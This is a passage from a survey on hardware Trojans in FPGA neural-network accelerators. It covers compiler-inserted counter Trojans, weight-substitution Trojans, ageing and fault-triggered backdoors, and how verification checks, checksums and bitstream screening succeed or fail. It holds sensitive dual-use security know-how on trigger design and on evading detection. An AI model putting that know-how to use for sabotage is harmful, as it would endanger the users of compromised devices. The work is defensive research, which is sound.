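Masking, checksums and sensors protect an accelerator only if the chip contains the circuit the designer intended. A supply-chain attacker can change that circuit, and often the defences too, because both tend to come from the same suppliers and tools.

### Ways in

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, claim to be the first to apply hardware Trojans to neural networks. They altered the circuits of individual neurons and left the weights unchanged. The trigger was a particular set of values inside the network, and the payload changed the outputs of a few neurons. In seven-layer digit classifiers, changing an average of 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth hidden layer was enough to make a chosen input produce a chosen class, and running the ordinary test images did not reveal the Trojan.

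Clements and Lao considered a manufactured chip and an attacker at the factory or a supplier. On an FPGA the circuit is a file, which gives an attacker more opportunities. Designers buy ready-made blocks, often in an encrypted form that they can use but not read, and rely on compilers to turn a trained network into a circuit. An attacker can also edit the finished bitstream, a process that *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes as tedious but well understood.

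A check can detect a Trojan only if it is done after the Trojan is inserted. Reading the source code doesn't reveal a Trojan that the compiler adds later, and checking the compiled circuit doesn't reveal one that someone adds by editing the bitstream.

### A Trojan from the compiler

The FINN compiler builds a dataflow accelerator in stages. It rewrites the trained network as a graph, assigns a hardware unit to each layer and generates C++ code for the units. AMD's tools then turn the code into a bitstream. Ahmed and colleagues modified the middle stages so that the compiler marks the unit for the last layer and adds a Trojan to its code. The attack does not change the user's network or its weights, and the attacker needs no access to them, only to some part of the compiler.

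The Trojan counts inferences and changes the ten class scores when the count reaches a preset number, N. In periodic mode it acts on every Nth inference. In persistent mode it acts on the Nth inference and all later ones. The payload raises or lowers one class's score by a large number, or swaps the scores of two classes.

The team set N to 5 and the added or subtracted number to 255. They ran all six combinations on a PYNQ-Z1 board at 100 MHz, using a small fully connected network for MNIST digits and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 photographs.

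| Payload | Mode | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean design) | | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Add to one score | periodic | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Add to one score | persistent | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two scores | periodic | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two scores | persistent | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Subtract from one score | periodic | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Subtract from one score | persistent | 84.33% | 78.84% |

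These results are close to what we would expect from the design. Adding 255 to the score of class 3 makes the network answer 3, which is correct for one image in ten. If this happens on every fifth CIFAR-10 image, the expected accuracy is 0.8 × 84.19% + 0.2 × 10%, or 69.4%. The mildest version lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.90 percentage points, which an owner could easily attribute to a slightly worse network.

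The Trojan added up to 922 lookup tables to the MNIST design (6.71%) and up to 635 to the CIFAR-10 design (2.5%). Speed stayed within 3.5% of the clean designs. The paper reports that power stayed within 9 mW of the baseline, although its table includes one version that drew 11 mW less. Ten of the twelve infected designs drew less power than the clean ones. Extra logic doesn't normally save power, so most of the difference probably comes from the software placing each build differently. This variation makes power-based detection even harder. Even the extra lookup tables are noticeable only by comparison with a clean build, and this user's builds all come from the compromised compiler.

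At selected stages, FINN simulates the circuit and compares the output with a reference. But it simulates a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the Trojan's counter never gets beyond the first inference. Even a million images tested this way would all give correct results. Running five images in a row without a reset would have exposed the Trojan, as long as the test compared the raw scores. If it compared only class labels, a swap of classes 3 and 7 would show up only if the fifth image belonged to one of them.

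### Weights that change on the way in

A compiler like FINN builds a circuit for one particular network, but the supplier of a general-purpose accelerator doesn't know which network the customer will run. Warnecke and colleagues therefore designed a Trojan that an attacker can program after delivery, and put it into AMD's Vitis AI processing unit on a ZCU104 board. AMD encrypts the unit's description before distributing it, but the encryption standard has known weaknesses, so Warnecke and colleagues consider it feasible to recover the description, change it and encrypt it again.

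The unit cannot hold a whole network, so it loads the weights in portions from external memory. The Trojan compares the address of each portion with a stored list. When it finds a match, a shift register marks which of the incoming 16-byte lines to replace, and a multiplexer substitutes lines from the Trojan's own memory. The substitution happens before the unit starts computing and adds no clock cycles.

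To use the Trojan, the attacker extracts the network from a device in service and calculates which weights to change. In the experiment, with 30 weights changed, a traffic-sign classifier classified stop signs as right-of-way signs 78.15% of the time when a pattern covered 6.25% of the image. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean network after conversion to eight-bit weights. The paper describes the 30 weights as 0.069% of the parameters, but this percentage appears to count only the final layer's parameters.

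The Trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24%. The attack requires access to both the supply chain and a delivered device, which Warnecke and colleagues think is realistic for states and large companies. They simplified one step by loading the replacement weights through a bitstream update, whereas a fixed chip would need a hidden programming interface.

As with *Deep-Dup*, the stored weights are correct and only the received ones are wrong, so some of the same checks should work. A hash of the on-chip memory would detect the replaced lines, but a hash of the data bus would not, because the Trojan acts after the bus. A checksum with the original column sums should catch most changes that affect the output, but if the sums arrive through the same loading circuit, the Trojan could adjust them too.

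Warnecke and colleagues suggest sending the weights in a permuted order so that the Trojan can no longer find the ones it is meant to replace. Random transfer order also made the fault attack *Deep-Dup* less effective. The measure therefore hinders both attacks, but it does not reveal or remove the Trojan.

### What a passed check proves

Longer tests without a reset could expose some trojans like the one in *FINN-Tro*. They are best run on the FPGA itself, which is much faster than simulation. At about 2,000 images a second, the CIFAR-10 accelerator would reach a trigger set at one million inferences in a little over eight minutes. But with a 32-bit counter, an attacker can delay the trigger for 4.3 billion inferences, or 25 days, and ten more bits extend that to 70 years. Ahmed and colleagues also plan to study triggers that respond to the input, which a long run on ordinary images might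 never activate.

The owner could use the reset as a defence. Reloading the bitstream returns every flip-flop to its initial value, so an accelerator reloaded daily would never reach a trigger set at 25 days. This would stop a simple counter Trojan from acting, but it would not reveal the Trojan. The defence would fail if the Trojan stored its count outside the FPGA.

**Equivalence checking** uses software to try to prove, without test inputs, that two descriptions of a circuit give the same output for every input. If they don't, the software produces a counterexample. If the proof also allows the stored bits to have any value, the size of N no longer matters, because the software can start from a state in which the counter is about to reach N. Such a check could find the *FINN-Tro* Trojan by comparing the finished circuit with the trained network, but not by comparing it with the generated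 C++ code, which also contains the Trojan.

Ahmed and colleagues say that third-party accelerator generators typically lack a robust equivalence check between the model and the hardware code. Proving equivalence for a complete network would be very demanding, but designers could try one layer at a time. For a purchased block, it is hard to find a trustworthy reference for comparison. Warnecke and colleagues point out that if the supplier inserted the Trojan, there may be no clean version, and the supplier would also carry out the formal verification.

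**Information-flow checking** determines whether one signal can influence another. For a classifier, a useful rule is that nothing left over from earlier inferences may affect the current result. The *FINN-Tro* counter breaks this rule whatever the value of N. For the processing unit in *Evil from Within*, the rule could be that only data from the bus may determine the weights in on-chip memory. Writing such a rule requires knowledge of the block's internals, which Warnecke and colleagues see as an obstacle. The method also misses a Trojan that swaps two scores when it detects a particular image, because the rules allow the image to influence every score.

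Reproducible builds let two people compile the same source with the same tools on separate machines and compare the resulting files bit by bit. If a rogue employee had modified FINN on a company's build server, a build made elsewhere would differ from the company's. If an attacker had modified the version that everyone downloads, the files would match because both would contain the same Trojan.

**Independent builds** use different tools, such as FINN for one accelerator and hls4ml for the other. The files will differ, so the owner has to compare the accelerators' outputs instead. On an AMD chip, both designs would normally pass through AMD's software, which could insert a Trojan into both.

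Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing the accelerator with a software version of the same quantised network, which takes fewer resources. If a processor rechecks a random 1% of inferences, it will need an average of 500 inferences to catch a Trojan that corrupts every fifth result. A Trojan that acts only once, on one chosen image, has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

| Check | What a pass proves | What can still get through |
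|---|---|---|
| Single-input simulation with a reset | those inputs give correct results on the first inference | counter triggers; rare inputs |
| Long run without a reset | that sequence of inputs gives correct results | later or rarer triggers |
| Equivalence check | the circuit computes the same function as the reference | a Trojan in the reference; later changes; leakage; ageing |
| Information-flow check | the chosen signals have no forbidden influence | wrong results computed from permitted signals |
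| Reproducible build | another machine produces the same file | a Trojan in the shared source or tools |
| Independent build | two designs agree on the tested inputs | a Trojan in a shared tool; untested triggers |
| Authenticated bitstream | the file is the one that the key holder approved | a Trojan added before approval |

### Defences from a compromised tool

Running two identical copies side by side does not protect against *FINN-Tro*, because both copies reach a count of five at the same time and give the same wrong answer. Placing or wiring the copies differently does not prevent this common-mode failure.

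Running every image twice on the same accelerator works somewhat better. In periodic mode with N set to 5, the Trojan acts on the first run of the third image but not the second, so the two results will usually differ. In persistent mode it corrupts both runs of the third image and every later run, so the comparison never detects it. If N were 6, the two results would differ once, then match but be wrong from then on. An operator who dismissed that one mismatch as a transient fault would get no other warning.

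A compromised compiler can also generate the checker. It could connect the checker to the scores from before the Trojan changes them, or connect the alarm wire to a constant. The owner can test for a dead alarm by deliberately causing an error, but this may not reveal a checker connected in the wrong place.

The compiler could also disable a voltage or timing sensor, but this would hardly be necessary, because such a sensor would not detect a Trojan that only changes scores.

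A check outside the suspect tools is more useful. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 512 inputs and 10 outputs, so recomputing it takes 5,120 multiplications per image. At full speed that is about ten million a second, which the ARM processor on the PYNQ-Z1 should handle. A weighted checksum would take even less work and would also detect swapped scores. The accelerator would have to pass the last layer's inputs to the processor, and a Trojan in an earlier layer would escape this check. The software also needs to come from a source the attacker does not control.

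### Watching the control signals

In *Trojan-Resilient NTT*, Paul, Guha and Chakrabarti (2026) protect a circuit that computes the number-theoretic transform (NTT), which speeds up polynomial multiplication in encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Like a neural-network accelerator, the circuit sends data through a pipeline in a fixed order.

Paul and colleagues' design concentrates on the control signals that determine when each part of the pipeline starts, reads or writes. A four-bit register generates most of these signals. A separate shift register predicts their expected values, and a comparator raises an alarm if the two differ. A counter also checks that each part stays active for the expected 1,024 clock cycles. Paul and colleagues prefer the shift register to a copy of the control register because tampering with the main logic could also affect the copy. The shift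 register is not fully separate, however, because it takes its first bit from the main circuit's read signal.

To test the design on an Artix-7 FPGA, the team blocked randomly chosen control signals at random moments. They report that the monitors detected every fault and that the design then corrected it. The results table lists about 18.9 million injected faults, although the text describes 1/64 as many runs. One in 1,024 random patterns would have blocked no signal, so the claim presumably covers only faults that had some effect. Adding the detection circuits increased the design's use of logic slices by 8.7% and its energy use by 2%.

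The experiment emulated Trojans with injected faults rather than hiding a real one in the design. Its monitors should therefore respond the same way if a clock glitch blocks a control signal. An accelerator could use similar counters, because its layers also run for predictable numbers of cycles. These counters would not catch the *FINN-Tro* Trojan changing a score, since Paul and colleagues do not check data signals. If the expected cycle count came from the infected build, it would also include any delay caused by the Trojan. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may fail if the Trojan is inside the monitor.

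After repeated faults, the system reloads the circuit's bitstream or loads another version into a different part of the chip. This could help if the damage is limited to one part of the chip or occurred after loading. But if the same compromised tool made all the versions, loading any of them would bring the Trojan back.

### From a power trace to a Trojan

An FPGA that authenticates its bitstream checks a cryptographic tag or signature before accepting it. This prevents an attacker from altering the file after approval, provided the keys stay secret and the chip carries out the check correctly. It would not have stopped *FINN-Tro*, because the owner would have approved the infected bitstream. Encryption, by contrast, keeps the contents of the file secret.

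Researchers have recovered bitstream encryption keys from several FPGAs by measuring the chips' power consumption during decryption. With the key, an attacker can read the design, add a Trojan and encrypt the result. The FPGA will accept the modified bitstream if it checks nothing else, or if the same secret also protects the authentication tag. A physical attacker who starts with only a side channel can thus gain the powers of a supply-chain attacker. Warnecke and colleagues warn that bitstream protection is difficult to apply correctly, and cite a full break of the encryption on Xilinx's 7-series FPGAs.

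The accelerator's side-channel defences cannot prevent this, because its noise generators and masked circuits do not exist until the FPGA has decrypted and loaded the bitstream that describes them. The decryption circuit is a fixed part of the chip, so only the manufacturer can protect it. Public-key signatures avoid part of the problem. The chip needs only the public key to check them, so measuring its power consumption cannot reveal the private signing key.

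Leakage can also help an attacker prepare a Trojan. Ahmed and colleagues cite an experiment that used on-chip power traces to recover the degree of parallelism and the number formats of FINN accelerators with over 95% accuracy. The attack in *Evil from Within* requires the network's weights, and masking and hiding could make these harder to obtain through side channels, but would not help if the attacker could copy them from external memory.

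A Trojan can create a side channel. MaskedNet's control experiment showed that masking fails without fresh random numbers. A Trojan of only a few gates could cause this failure by replacing the random bits with zeros after a trigger. The network's answers would stay correct, so even a proof that the circuit computes the right function would not reveal the change.

The equivalence check would have to compare the individual shares with those of a trusted masked design. A health check on the random numbers could also work if it measured them where the masked circuit uses them, not at the generator's output. The protected NTT avoids one version of this problem by applying its masks inside the transform, where a Trojan outside the transform cannot remove them, although one inside still could.

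### Trojans that depend on faults

Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, describe a Trojan that needs no extra gates. It swaps the input wires of selected adders inside a multiplier. The result stays correct because B + C equals C + B, but the swap changes which transistors are under the electrical stress that ages them. An attacker can choose swaps that make the slowest path age faster, until signals arrive too late for the clock.

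In simulations of a 22 nm custom chip, rewiring the slowest path of an eight-bit multiplier made its delay after four years 29% longer than with normal ageing. When the attacker rewired all the adders, 16% of input pairs produced late results. Convolutional networks lost 51% accuracy on average, even with a timing margin large enough for four years of normal ageing.

An equivalence check would correctly pass this design, because its function hasn't changed. Fault defences are much more useful here. A delay sensor on the affected path could give early warning, and checksums could detect the wrong products once they appear. Two identical accelerators might still fail in the same way if they had aged under similar loads.

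The result does not carry over directly to an ordinary FPGA design, because the chip's built-in multipliers are fixed and the manufacturer or someone in the factory would have to make the change. Heidary and Joardar did not test whether an attacker could get the same effect by rearranging the inputs of lookup tables.

Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, plant a backdoor in the network's weights and use a physical fault to trigger it. The fault changes one byte inside the network to 127, and the altered weights turn that byte into a high score for the attacker's chosen class. Without the fault, the network behaves normally. Inspecting the input image does not reveal the attack because the image never contains a trigger.

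The team demonstrated the attack on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. Electromagnetic pulses aimed at a single multiply-and-add instruction produced the right fault in 13% of attempts, and the first success took a median of six tries. Every successful fault activated the backdoor. Four established backdoor detectors all missed the CIFAR-10 version whose trigger was in the second convolution layer, although three of them caught a conventional backdoor triggered by a pixel.

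The experiment did not use an FPGA. A voltage drop on a shared FPGA would probably disturb more than one value, and the team left backdoors triggered by larger fault patterns to future work. Hashing the weights would not protect against a backdoor planted before the owner calculated the reference signature.

A fault check can block the trigger even though the network itself is compromised. Hommes and colleagues tested this by copying each input byte twice, adding and subtracting a different random number each time, and comparing the results. In 500 attempts with single pulses, the check raised an alarm 21.4% of the time and no fault got through. Two well-timed faults could defeat it, but the team's equipment could not produce strong enough pulses in quick succession.

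The same method turns one multiply-and-add instruction into ten. For an FPGA accelerator, a layer checksum would add much less overhead and should detect the same kind of error, because it compares the layer's output with its actual input and weights, even if those weights contain a backdoor. However, the designer must set a strict threshold, because Hommes and colleagues found that the same one-byte fault had no effect on a clean network's accuracy. A threshold based on what a clean network tolerates could therefore miss the trigger.

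## Which defences can be combined in three deployments

No family of defences covers every attack on an accelerator, so a complete design needs several. The table below shows how strong the evidence is for using each defence against each attack. "FPGA network" means researchers tested the defence against that attack on a neural network running on an FPGA. "Other circuits" means they tested it only on something else, such as an AES module, a microcontroller or a custom chip. "Argued" means the defence should have some effect because of how it works, but this has not been tested. A defence that did badly in a test still counts as tested.

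| Defence family | Voltage faults | Clock faults | Power side channels | Weight tampering | Trojans | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening tenants' circuits | other circuits | not covered | other circuits | argued | argued | co-tenant |
| Voltage and clock sensors | other circuits | other circuits | not covered | argued | other circuits | co-tenant or physical |
| Hiding the power trace | argued | argued | FPGA network | argued | not covered | co-tenant or physical |
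| Repeated computation | argued | FPGA network | not covered | FPGA network | argued | co-tenant or physical |
| Checksums and control checks | argued | other circuits | not covered | argued | other circuits | co-tenant or physical |
| Hashed or authenticated weights | not covered | not covered | not covered | other circuits | argued | anyone who can change external memory |
| Masking | not covered | not covered | FPGA network | not covered | not covered | anyone who can measure power |
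| Checks on the design and bitstream | not covered | not covered | not covered | argued | other circuits | supply-chain |

Only four of the 40 cells have a test on an FPGA neural network, and no family of defences has been tested on such a network against both faults and power side channels. The test of repeated computation against weight tampering used modelled changes to the weights instead of a physical attack.

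The sensor row omits some results on FPGA networks because they concern accidental failures. Meyers reports in *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators* that on-chip voltage sensors detected faults in less than a second with negligible extra hardware. A deliberate attack is a harder test because an accelerator that classifies 2,000 images a second could return hundreds of wrong answers before the sensors detected the fault.

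### Designs that face two kinds of attack

No published FPGA neural-network accelerator appears to have been tested against two of the three attack classes with all its defences switched on. The closest design is SKIVA, a processor that combines masking with repeated computation. Kiaei, Mercadier and colleagues (2021) built it on an FPGA and present it in *Custom Instruction Support for Modular Defense Against Side-Channel and Fault Attacks*.

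Each 32-bit register in SKIVA can hold one bit from each of 32 encryptions, and the programmer can run fewer encryptions at once to add protection. With two shares and two copies of each share, every bit takes four places, so the register has room for eight encryptions. Repeating each round of the cipher a little later halves this to four. The strongest setting combines four shares, four copies of each share and repeated rounds, and uses all 32 places for one encryption.

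Kiaei and colleagues measured power leakage on the board and analysed fault detection in theory and by experiment. They found that storing some copies in inverted form leaks less than storing identical copies, so the choice of fault defence affected the side channel. However, they protected AES rather than a neural network, and SKIVA's instructions work on single bits, whereas most networks mainly perform multi-bit multiplications.

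Sapui (2026), in *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, uses both power analysis and voltage faults to attack FPGA classifiers based on hyperdimensional computing. These classifiers represent each input as a very long vector and compare it with a stored vector for each class. They tolerate random errors well, but targeted faults still caused misclassifications that the attacker chose. The thesis includes a randomisation defence against the power attack and separate countermeasures against the voltage faults, but its abstract reports no test of the two together. Meyers also covers two separate methods, training that reduces leakage and sensors that detect faults.

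The custom chip in *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks* uses the same cryptographic circuits to verify weights and detect glitches. Lee and colleagues describe a design of this kind that detected all of 3 million clock glitches and 100,000 electromagnetic glitches, with 5.9% more area. These results are strong evidence that the design detects faults that disturb the whole chip, but they provide little evidence about precise faults that miss the sensor. The design also does not hide the power trace.

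### A shared cloud card

Suppose several tenants rent parts of one FPGA card and one of them runs a neural network. The provider controls the chip and that tenant controls the model, so neither can install every layer of the defence.

| Layer | Who installs it | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Structural screening and a power limit for the whole chip | provider | that harmful circuits look different from harmless ones |
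| Voltage sensors and a fast shut-off | provider | that it knows which region to switch off |
| Hash of the weights after they arrive on the chip | tenant | the reference signatures |
| Checksum on each layer | tenant | that the original column sums arrive unchanged |
| Shuffled or more parallel computation | tenant | that neighbours cannot learn the random order |

Each layer makes up for a weakness in another. If a power-wasting circuit gets past screening and the shut-off acts too late to protect the inference in progress, the tenant's checksum can still detect the wrong result, and the tenant then reruns the inference. This combination doesn't require the provider to know the model or the tenant to use a forbidden sensor.

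The tenant also has to hide its power trace without a bank of ring oscillators. It can do this by computing several channels of a convolution layer at once so that their power consumption overlaps. According to *Defending Side Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel Level Parallelization* (2025), this reduced the average success rate of an attack to about 24% on LeNet-5 and below 4.5% on VGG-16 and MobileNet. For the two larger networks, the correct value ranked between 100th and 130th on average, which is about what random guessing would achieve if the attack was ranking the 256 possible values of an eight-bit weight.

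Parallel channels and leakage-reducing training use only ordinary logic, so they should pass screening. With more parallelism, however, more multipliers start at the same moment. The accelerator itself then causes larger voltage changes, and the provider may have to loosen its alarm threshold.

Eavesdropping remains the main threat because the hiding methods only reduce the leakage. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* lists noise injection, randomised scheduling and input masking as defences that researchers still need to explore.

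Screening also doesn't cover data that arrives later. Meyers shows that crafted weight updates can raise a network's power consumption while largely preserving its accuracy, and lists a related 2026 paper on a neural network that wastes power to inject faults remotely. Such an attacker would look like an ordinary customer to the provider. Renting the whole chip to one customer, as Amazon does, removes both problems, though the customer still has to trust the provider.

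### An edge device in an attacker's hands

On a device such as a roadside camera, the designer can install almost any defence, including ring oscillators, but the attacker can change the voltage, clock and temperature, and can read or replace the external memory.

| Layer | Who installs it | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted and authenticated bitstream | chip manufacturer builds it in; designer sets the keys | the chip's fixed decryption circuit |
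| Encrypted and authenticated external memory | designer | a secret key on the chip |
| Masking for a small network, hiding for a large one | designer | fresh random numbers |
| Clock monitor that clears keys without a clock edge | designer | that it still works when cold or old |
| Checksums, one for each share if the network is masked | designer | the original column sums |
| Tamper-detecting enclosure | device manufacturer | that it notices every way in |

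Authenticated encryption encrypts each block of memory and attaches a tag that depends on a secret key. An attacker who changes the block cannot calculate the new tag. Lee and colleagues point out that the attacker could still put back an old block with its old tag, so the tag should also include a counter. Without one, the attacker might undo a model update by restoring an older model with a known flaw. The tag normally depends on the block's address too, so if the chip checks the tag after receiving the data, the check should also catch the duplicated packages in *Deep-Dup*.

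The main overhead is extra memory traffic. An accelerator reads its data in tiles, and if a tile covers only part of an authenticated block, the chip has to fetch the whole block to check it. Choosing the blocks well improved performance by up to 33% in work that Lee and colleagues cite. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated reads and encryption where neighbouring tiles overlap, and cuts the performance overhead by over 12%. *SeDA* (2025) notes that a single encryption engine is too slow for an accelerator, while several engines take up a lot of hardware. It claims almost no slowdown for its integrity checks.

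Encryption also gives the attacker a new target, the key. A network may have millions of secret weights, which are hard to recover one by one from a power trace, but a single 128-bit key decrypts them all, and power analysis of ciphers is a mature technique. The encryption engine therefore needs masking even if the network is too large to mask.

The network's architecture remains exposed. Lee and colleagues explain that encryption hides the data on the memory bus but not the addresses, which show how large each layer is and when it starts. An attacker can use these addresses to time a fault, so the checksums have to cover every layer and the steps between them. An attacker could still defeat the combination with a precise laser fault, or by heating a masked circuit or freezing the chip. The enclosure is the only defence in the table that applies to all three, and a single breach would be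 enough to expose the chip to them.

### An accelerator built with outside tools

When the compiler or a purchased block might contain a Trojan, the owner has to install the checks, because the supplier cannot credibly check itself. The most useful defence is to have the processor outside the generated circuit recheck the last layer for every image and the whole network for a random sample of images. The owner has to trust the processor, its software and the trained model, but not the accelerator's compiler.

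The owner can also examine the bitstream before loading it. *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues, 2026) describes BLADEI, a classifier trained to recognise Trojans in raw bitstreams without the source code or a clean copy of the design. In a test on files for the PYNQ-Z1 board, it caught 127 of 134 infected files. The test set was a fifth of 1,383 files, so about 143 were harmless. If BLADEI matched its average accuracy of 91% in this test, it also rejected about 18 of the harmless files.

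*FINN-Tro* used the same board, but neither team reports running BLADEI on the infected accelerators. They would probably be hard for BLADEI to detect. Its files were variants of 23 benchmark designs such as ciphers and small processors, and the families listed include no neural networks. The contents of the Trojan's 635 lookup tables take up about 5 kB of a roughly 4 MB file, and its wiring takes up some more. One part of the classifier reads only 4,096 bytes of each file, and the other uses statistics that such a small change would barely affect.

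Rahaman and colleagues recommend performance counters, which record how a network runs and reveal unusual behaviour with little overhead. The counters would add little here, because the Trojan of Ahmed and colleagues hardly changed the accelerator's speed. Lee and colleagues describe a stronger option, in which the chip proves each result to an outside verifier by answering a series of mathematical challenges. A chip with wrong outputs has a negligible chance of answering them all correctly, however rare the trigger is. The proof adds overhead to the design and does not detect a Trojan that leaks data while leaving the outputs correct.

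After these checks, the owner signs the bitstream so that nobody can change it later. A Trojan that corrupts an early layer on one chosen image could still get through every check except the proof, and one that only leaks secrets could get through the proof as well.

### Stopping or continuing after an alarm

An alarm that wipes the keys protects the model, but it also lets an attacker shut down the accelerator by triggering the alarm. Someone who has stolen the device can already disconnect the power, so the alarm gives them no new way to deny service. But a co-tenant, or someone who can reach a camera for only a minute, gains a good deal because the wipe has lasting effects.

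Recovery time makes the problem worse when defences are combined. BLADEI needs 16.4 seconds to check a bitstream on the PYNQ-Z1's processor. If the device wipes itself after every alarm and checks the bitstream again before restarting, one brief disturbance every 17 seconds keeps it out of service.

Stahle-Smith and colleagues propose a circuit that would reduce the slowest step from 15 seconds to about 46 milliseconds, but the classifier would still take 1.4 seconds. The circuit would be built in the FPGA's own logic, so it could not check the first bitstream, which must load the circuit onto the chip.

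A better arrangement gives each alarm its own response. A stopped clock or an impossible temperature suggests an attempt to read secrets, so the device should clear its keys. A failed checksum suggests a wrong result, so the accelerator should withhold it and try again. The CIFAR-10 accelerator of Ahmed and colleagues processes an image every half millisecond at full speed. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, which is enough time for several attempts. An accelerator that already runs at full capacity has no spare time to retry.

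Repeated attempts will fail if the attack continues. Lee and colleagues note that real-time applications may need to correct errors without interruption, which requires more redundancy than detecting them. Without correction, the larger system needs a safe way to act when it has no answer. For example, a vehicle could slow down while a slower processor takes over the classification. The designer should also limit how many times the accelerator retries, because endless retries deny service just as a shutdown does.

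### A cost budget

The Trojan-free CIFAR-10 accelerator from *FINN-Tro* is a useful example because Ahmed and colleagues published its size and speed. It uses 47.87% of the PYNQ-Z1's 53,200 lookup tables and classifies 1,995 images a second at 100 MHz. The budget below adds defences for use as an edge device, with the lookup-table count for each taken from that defence's own experiment.

| Block | Lookup tables | Share of the chip |
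|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 25,500 | 47.9% |
| 36 programmable ring oscillators | 4,600 | 8.7% |
| Noise generator the size of AIAShield | 8,250 | 15.5% |
| Heater for the clock monitor | 4,500 | 8.5% |
| One checksum per layer (estimate) | 3,200 | 6.0% |
| Total | about 46,000 | about 86% |

The checksums add more overhead here than in an eight-bit network. Each weight in this accelerator has one bit, but a sum of 64 weights can range from −64 to 64 and takes eight bits. One checksum for a layer with 64 filters therefore uses about as many resources as eight filters, or an eighth of the layer. The overhead is proportionally smaller in wider layers, so the estimate is somewhat high for a plain checksum.

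Masking does not fit. MaskedNet, by Dubey and colleagues, needed 2.7 times as many lookup tables as its unprotected version. At that ratio, this accelerator would need 68,800, which is more than the chip has. A second copy of the accelerator doesn't fit either, because one copy already uses 71% of the memory blocks. The designer could still run each inference twice on the same circuit.

The clock may also have to slow down. Suppose that a fuller chip needs longer wires, which add 10% to the slowest path. Suppose also that the noise oscillators lower the voltage by 5%, which adds about 13% in the earlier formula. If the accelerator has no spare time at 100 MHz, the new clock speed is

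100 MHz / (1.10 × 1.13) ≈ 80 MHz

and the accelerator classifies about 1,600 images a second. If it also runs every inference twice, it manages 800. Both delays are assumptions, since the papers behind the table did not measure how their defences affect the clock of an accelerator like this one.

Even the total of 86% is uncertain. A different design that Stahle-Smith and colleagues built for the same board used 62% of the lookup tables but 97% of the slices, the small groups into which the chip divides those tables. Design software spreads circuits out when it has room, so it could probably pack them more tightly. But a design can run out of usable space or wiring well before it runs out of lookup tables.

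On the PYNQ-Z1, the sensors from Yao and colleagues and AIAShield together take 24% of the lookup tables and equal half the size of the accelerator. Their published overheads, 4.1% for the sensors and 10.1% for AIAShield, should not be added to give 14.2%, because the first is a share of a whole chip and the second is relative to a large accelerator.

Other figures have similar problems:

- Sources measure area differently. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the area overhead of Boolean masking as 5.9 times, whereas BoMaNet's lookup tables alone grew 5.4 times.
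- Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *ModuloNET*, compare their design with earlier protected ones, which does not show the cost relative to an unprotected network.
- The masked custom chip needs only 5.5 times the energy partly because its weights are all powers of two. According to Lee and colleagues, the same kind of masking raised energy use 37.9 times with ordinary multiplications.

Some overheads also multiply. If masking makes an accelerator take 2.3 times as many clock cycles as the unprotected version, running everything twice raises that to 4.6 times. The tests differ too, so two designs with the same overhead may offer very different protection. One may have withstood tests with 100,000 power traces and another tests with 2 million, on boards with different amounts of noise.

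### More defences, more to verify

The defences in the budget add about 20,500 lookup tables to an accelerator of 25,500, so the owner has 80% more circuitry to check for Trojans. The added circuitry is also harder to check, because a designer can compare the accelerator's arithmetic with the trained network but has no such reference for a noise generator or a delay sensor. Those circuits work by affecting the voltage or responding to it, and an equivalence check does not model either.

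An attacker can also use the added blocks. A Trojan normally needs a large circuit to cause a voltage drop, but in this design it could switch on all the noise oscillators at once with a few gates. Another small Trojan could trigger the alarm repeatedly to deny service. A fixed limit on how many oscillators can start together would reduce the first risk, as long as the compiler that might contain the Trojan does not also build the limiter.

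The programmable ring oscillator provides both hiding and fault detection, which leaves less to verify than two separate blocks would. But a single flaw in it could disable both defences.

Combining defences also adds maintenance. If an accelerator's weights are compiled into the bitstream, each new model needs a new build, and the owner then has to recalculate the column sums, recalibrate the sensors, prepare a new noise schedule and repeat the Trojan checks. If this takes weeks, the owner may be tempted to skip some of it.

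### How to test a combination

An experiment with four defences (sensors, noise, masking and checksums) would need 12 versions of the accelerator: one with no defence, four with one defence each, six with a pair, and one with all four. Each version should be tested without an attack and against voltage faults, clock faults, power analysis, weight tampering and a Trojan, which makes 72 tests. The small MNIST accelerator from *FINN-Tro* would be a practical choice, on a larger chip than the PYNQ-Z1 so that the masked versions fit.

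For power analysis, the team would measure how many traces the attacker needs to recover a fixed set of weights. For faults and Trojans, it would count the wrong results that reach the user without an alarm. It would measure false alarms, accuracy, speed and power consumption in tests without an attack.

Let T₀ be the number of traces needed with no defence, T_A and T_B the numbers with one defence each, and T_AB the number with both. The interaction is then

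R = (T_AB × T₀) / (T_A × T_B)

If the defences do not affect each other, R is 1. In an invented example, an attack needs 1,000 traces without protection, 10,000 with noise and 800 with checksums, because the checksums leak a little. With both, it should need 8,000 (1,000 × 10 × 0.8). If it needs 4,000, R is 0.5, and the pair gives half the expected protection.

If two fault detectors miss faults independently, the share of faults that both miss should be the product of their individual miss rates. For example, if sensors miss 10% of faults and checksums miss 5%, together they should miss 0.5%. A measured rate of 2% would mean that they tend to miss the same faults.

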